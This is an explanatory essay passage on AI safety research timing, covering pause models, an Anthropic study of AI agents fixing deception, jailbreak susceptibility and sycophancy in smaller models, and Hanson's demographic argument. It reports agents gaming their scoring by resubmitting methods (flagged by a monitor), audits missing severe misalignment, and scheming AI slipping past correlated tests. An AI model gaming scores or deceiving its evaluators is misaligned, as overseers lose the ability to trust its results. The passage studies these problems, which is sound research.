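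One way a company can meet its research deadlines is to do safety research first. For 12 months, it puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no progress on capabilities. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of the total instead of half. The rest still goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

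This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for development at full speed. The 75% figure is for Gan's full assumed productivity. Full-speed development would be riskier at 69%, so the comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

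Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. The example supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay. In it, strict safety rules cut the risk from 75% to 40%. To derive the productivity of safety research, Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause and calculated that each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

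If the project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, with the same ceiling, the minimum would rise from 17.2 months to about 32. That is more than the 30 months available, so a promise that a regulator could have kept would become impossible to keep. Gan says the scenario's magnitudes are "judgments, not estimates".

The ceiling also permits a 77% chance of a catastrophe if the three companies together stay exactly at it for 30 months. The learning policy does much better because its hazard is far below the ceiling in most months.

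The model puts some numbers on Ord's argument about nearsightedness. If early safety knowledge remains useful, a 12-month pause works best when it starts immediately, cutting the risk from 75% to 15%. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete as AI advances, but stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 30% left by pausing immediately. Waiting too long is a worse mistake than pausing too early, because three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of full-speed development.

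If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing down increase the risk. Forcing developers to do their research with older AI models would add 17 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer and learn nothing from the delay.

### Can AI speed up safety research as much as capabilities?

If AI made both kinds of research twice as fast, the averages and standard deviations in the two-date example would all halve, and safety research would still be late 64% of the time. It would be late less often only if AI sped it up more than the other kind. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the question of whether AI could help alignment researchers as much as it helps those who build the next model.

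The best evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

Five agents worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results but never saw the test questions. They could not copy good behaviour from a stronger AI, and the evaluators disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

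For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents did not know about. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers, each with up to eight hours, proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

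Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic advertised that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the 20% is the average of six human proposals, and the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best of those.

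In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that same kind of audit, which covered only the ten faults. Such audits can also miss a lot. After its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe.

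A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study shows that AI can do a useful part of safety research quickly, but it does not measure how much AI speeds up the whole field. The result depended on quick trials, but Chen and colleagues worry that more serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If each trial took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need about 90 days to run 150 trials. Progress on safety would continue but might fall behind progress on capabilities, where results are easier to obtain.

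Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute expect a similar imbalance. Developers can usually measure whether a new model is more capable, but they can't safely give it the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use indirect tests and judge what the results mean. People often misjudge such questions, and AI trained to satisfy human judges will tend to make the mistakes those judges miss.

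Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a scheming AI. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if the tests fail independently, but 10% if they share the same hidden flaw. Research by many copies of one AI is especially likely to share flaws. Safety research can therefore appear to finish on time when its conclusion is convincing but wrong, and developers might discover the mistake only after deploying the AI.

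AI could speed up safety research considerably and still make it more likely to be late. Suppose AI makes measurable work ten times as fast and leaves everything else at human speed. If half of safety research and 90% of capabilities research are measurable (both shares are invented), safety research becomes 1.8 times as fast and capabilities research 5.3 times. In the two-date example, safety research would then take an average of 2.75 years and AI would arrive in about nine months, so safety research would be late 96% of the time.

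### A deadline for AI itself

AI research may also have a deadline. The economist Robin Hanson argues that the world's population will soon shrink and that innovation will nearly stop, perhaps for centuries, unless machines can replace the researchers lost first. He told Nothing Human that this follows from standard growth models.

Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on Hanson's blog from about 2023, estimates how much innovation is left. It assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which doubles every *D* years until the population peaks and then halves every *H* years. A shrinking economy produces only a finite amount, even over an infinite future. A growing economy that started at the same size would produce as much in

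*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

years. Hanson expected the peak in about 30 years. With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60, which corresponds to about 1.5 children per woman, *T* is 43. The world then has about 73 years' worth of innovation left at the old pace. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give 58 and 92.

These are years of progress at the old pace, not calendar years. On the same assumptions, an invention that needed 50 years at the old pace would take about 63, and one that needed 70 would take about 208. One that needed 80 would never arrive unless the population recovered. Hanson expects it to recover eventually, led by religious groups with many children, such as the Amish.

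Another economist, Charles Jones, reached a similar result in 2020. GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* contrasts his model with one in which AI automates research and growth accelerates. In a simple version of his model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If knowledge grows by 1% a year today and the population shrinks by 1% a year, the growth rate of knowledge halves every 69 years. Knowledge then levels off at about 2.7 times its present amount, or less if new ideas keep getting harder to find.

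The demographic half of the argument has good support. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that world fertility probably fell below the replacement rate in 2023. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) concludes that low fertility is likely to last. But Hanson's date for the population peak is early. The United Nations' main projection in 2024 put the peak in the 2080s, which would add about 30 years to his totals.

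The link from population to AI is weaker. One of Hanson's readers objected that better institutions could produce more innovation even with far fewer people. AI research also employs a tiny share of the world's workers, and that share can grow. If the workforce halved over sixty years while the share doing AI research doubled, the number of AI researchers would stay the same.

Most current forecasts also put AI's arrival before Hanson's peak in the 2050s, when the decline would begin. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was 2030, and the latest AI Impacts survey gives 2042. Forethought cites Ege Erdil, known for his late forecasts, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Hanson disagrees with these forecasters mainly about technology. In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he calls human-level AI before the pause only an "off chance".

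Population decline matters more for the later part of a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast implies a 20% chance that AGI arrives between 2065 and 2100, and a shrinking population could push some of that probability past 2100. Hanson warns that deliberately slowing AI would make his deadline harder to meet. That is a real concern for someone who expects AI in the 2080s, but if AI is due in 2042, a two-year pause still leaves about a decade before the peak he expects.
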